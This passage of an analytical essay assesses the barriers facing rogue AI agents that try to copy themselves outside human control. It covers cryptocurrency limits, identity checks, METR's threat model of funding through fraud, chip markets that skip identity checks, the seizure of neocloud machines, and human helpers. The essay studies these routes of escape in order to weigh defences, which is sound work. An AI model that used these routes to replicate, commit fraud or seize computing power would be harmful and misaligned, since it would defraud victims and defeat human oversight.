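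Several proposals would limit what agents can do with cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) suggests testing agents before they get access, adding off switches to programs that run on a blockchain, and extending fraud detection to harmful agents. Allen and colleagues also discuss spending caps and automatic suspension after unusual payments. Such limits could have helped the owner of the agent that ran up a $6,531 Amazon bill. They would do little against an agent if its builder had left them out and given it sole control of an ordinary wallet.

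Cryptocurrency rules are also hard to apply to such an agent. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that the regulators who wrote them did not expect software to make financial transactions with no human involved. The rules usually apply to an operator who is responsible for a service. If an agent holds its own key and nobody directs its payments, it is unclear who that operator would be.

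### Identity

A thorough identity check is probably the hardest of these obstacles for an agent on its own, because it has no passport and no face to show on camera. Allen and colleagues, citing the RepliBench tests, report that models struggled particularly with identity verification when trying to obtain the resources they needed to copy themselves. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

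An agent needs an identity only if a seller asks for one. Many sellers of cheap servers ask only for an email address and a payment. Chip providers and AI companies have more reason to check large customers, since they lose more from an unpaid bill, but no rule requires all of them to. If a seller rejects an agent's identity, the agent may take longer to find another identity than a human group would, because the group's members have real documents.

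A human helper largely removes the problem. The helper could lend the agent an account, as the owner did in the Amazon case, or set up a company and sign a contract for chips. The check then identifies the helper instead of the agent, so investigators still have someone to question.

### METR's argument that no barrier is decisive

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying outside human control. Agents might earn money through fraud, get chips with the help of people or companies, and spread out so widely that the authorities would find only some of them. METR estimated that agents taking 5% of the proceeds of business email fraud, the kind that RedVDS customers committed, would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

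Current prices support METR's view on money. Even $100 million a year would pay for about 133 installations of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each running on eight B300s. An agent that was good at fraud could afford to grow, but it would have to use a hosted or smaller model until it had earned enough for the chips.

METR also thought that agents might use gaming chips, which anyone can buy in a shop. This has become less practical for the best open-weight models because they have grown. Just holding K3's files would take 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and the cards would have to exchange data constantly. But smaller models have improved. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment, is about a hundredth of K3's size.

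Several barriers can work well together even if none is decisive. In the earlier four-step example, an agent had only a 13% chance of completing every step. It could try again, of course. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

But the attempts would not be independent, and the real chance would be lower, if every copy of the agent made the same mistake or if sellers warned each other after the first attempt. METR's conclusion is a good reason not to rely on any single seller and a strong reason for sellers to share what they learn, but it does not show that an agent would get past all of them.

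### Chip markets without identity checks

Some people who debate AI risk online think identity checks hardly matter, because anyone with money can already rent chips from many providers that ask almost nothing about who their customers are. Others doubt that renting chips this way would be enough for a runaway agent. They argue that running a model like K3 is difficult and expensive for a small operator, and that runaway agents would have far fewer chips than lawful companies.

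One possible source of computing power is decentralised networks, where owners around the world rent out their chips for cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues report that one network advertised savings of 50–70%, and another claimed its customers saved 70–85% compared with Amazon. They warn that a low hourly price can be misleading. Machines on these networks usually communicate over the public internet, so a job that needs several of them may run slowly and cost more in the end.

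Slow connections between machines are a serious problem for training large models but less of one for running them. Eight B300s in a single machine can exchange data directly, so the agent would not need a fast link to any other machine. If it had to use 32 H100s in four machines, the speed of the links between those machines would matter much more.

The claim that such markets already suffice is therefore convincing for smaller models, since two H100s rent for less than $4,000 a month and some sellers accept cryptocurrency. It is unproven for the largest models, because there seem to be no public figures on how many suitable machines are available without an identity check. The agent might also have to outbid companies willing to pay more than $10 an hour for each chip.

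Even when a market does not check its customers, the people who house the machines, pay for their electricity and connect them to the internet can turn customers away. They may not know what a customer is doing, but a victim or the police can tell them. If they ignore the warning, their internet provider can disconnect them, as McColo's did. This would work better against a few large sellers than against thousands of small ones.

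An agent might also take chips without paying. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that the next agents to go rogue will try to take over a *neocloud*, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, to run more copies of themselves. MindStudio, which sells AI software, reports that he considers neoclouds' security weak and urged them to improve it.

Identity checks would be useless against this, because the agent would never apply to be a customer. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the warning plausible, although the models involved did not move themselves to the company's machines. A neocloud would at least have a strong reason to look for missing capacity, since a machine with eight B300 GPUs earns about $2,083 a day.

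### What an agent lacks and what it may have

Unlike the Russians behind many bulletproof hosts, an agent has no citizenship and no government that must protect it from foreign courts. It could rent machines from a host in a country that ignores foreign complaints, but the host could drop it at any time, and the agent could not sue to get its money back.

On the other hand, police cannot arrest an agent, and the threat of prison is unlikely to discourage it. Prosecutors and sanctions offices would have to pressure its suppliers and helpers instead. That might work well with an American chip provider, but much less well with a host like Media Land.

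Speed helps an agent most where there are many sellers and purchases are automatic, as with servers and domain names. It helps less when a person has to approve the order or all the suitable chips are taken. Waiting also costs some agents less than others. An agent that pays per token can wait for weeks at almost no cost, while an agent that hosts its own model pays $62,496 a month for eight B300 GPUs even when they sit idle.

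Many copies can apply to many sellers at once, and a copy that stays online can replace those that go offline. But copies of the same model are likely to behave alike. Allen and colleagues observe that AI agents seem to be less diverse than people, and worry that many of them could fail in the same way. If copies set up their machines or choose domain names in the same way, a provider that finds one could find the rest, just as a shared computer name led Microsoft to thousands of RedVDS servers.

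Human helpers could make up for much of what an agent lacks. They can show a passport, sign a contract, collect hardware, and restart the agent after it has lost every machine. Some might help out of conviction and others for money, perhaps without knowing they work for an AI. But helpers can change their minds, keep the money, or report what they have seen, and police can arrest them.
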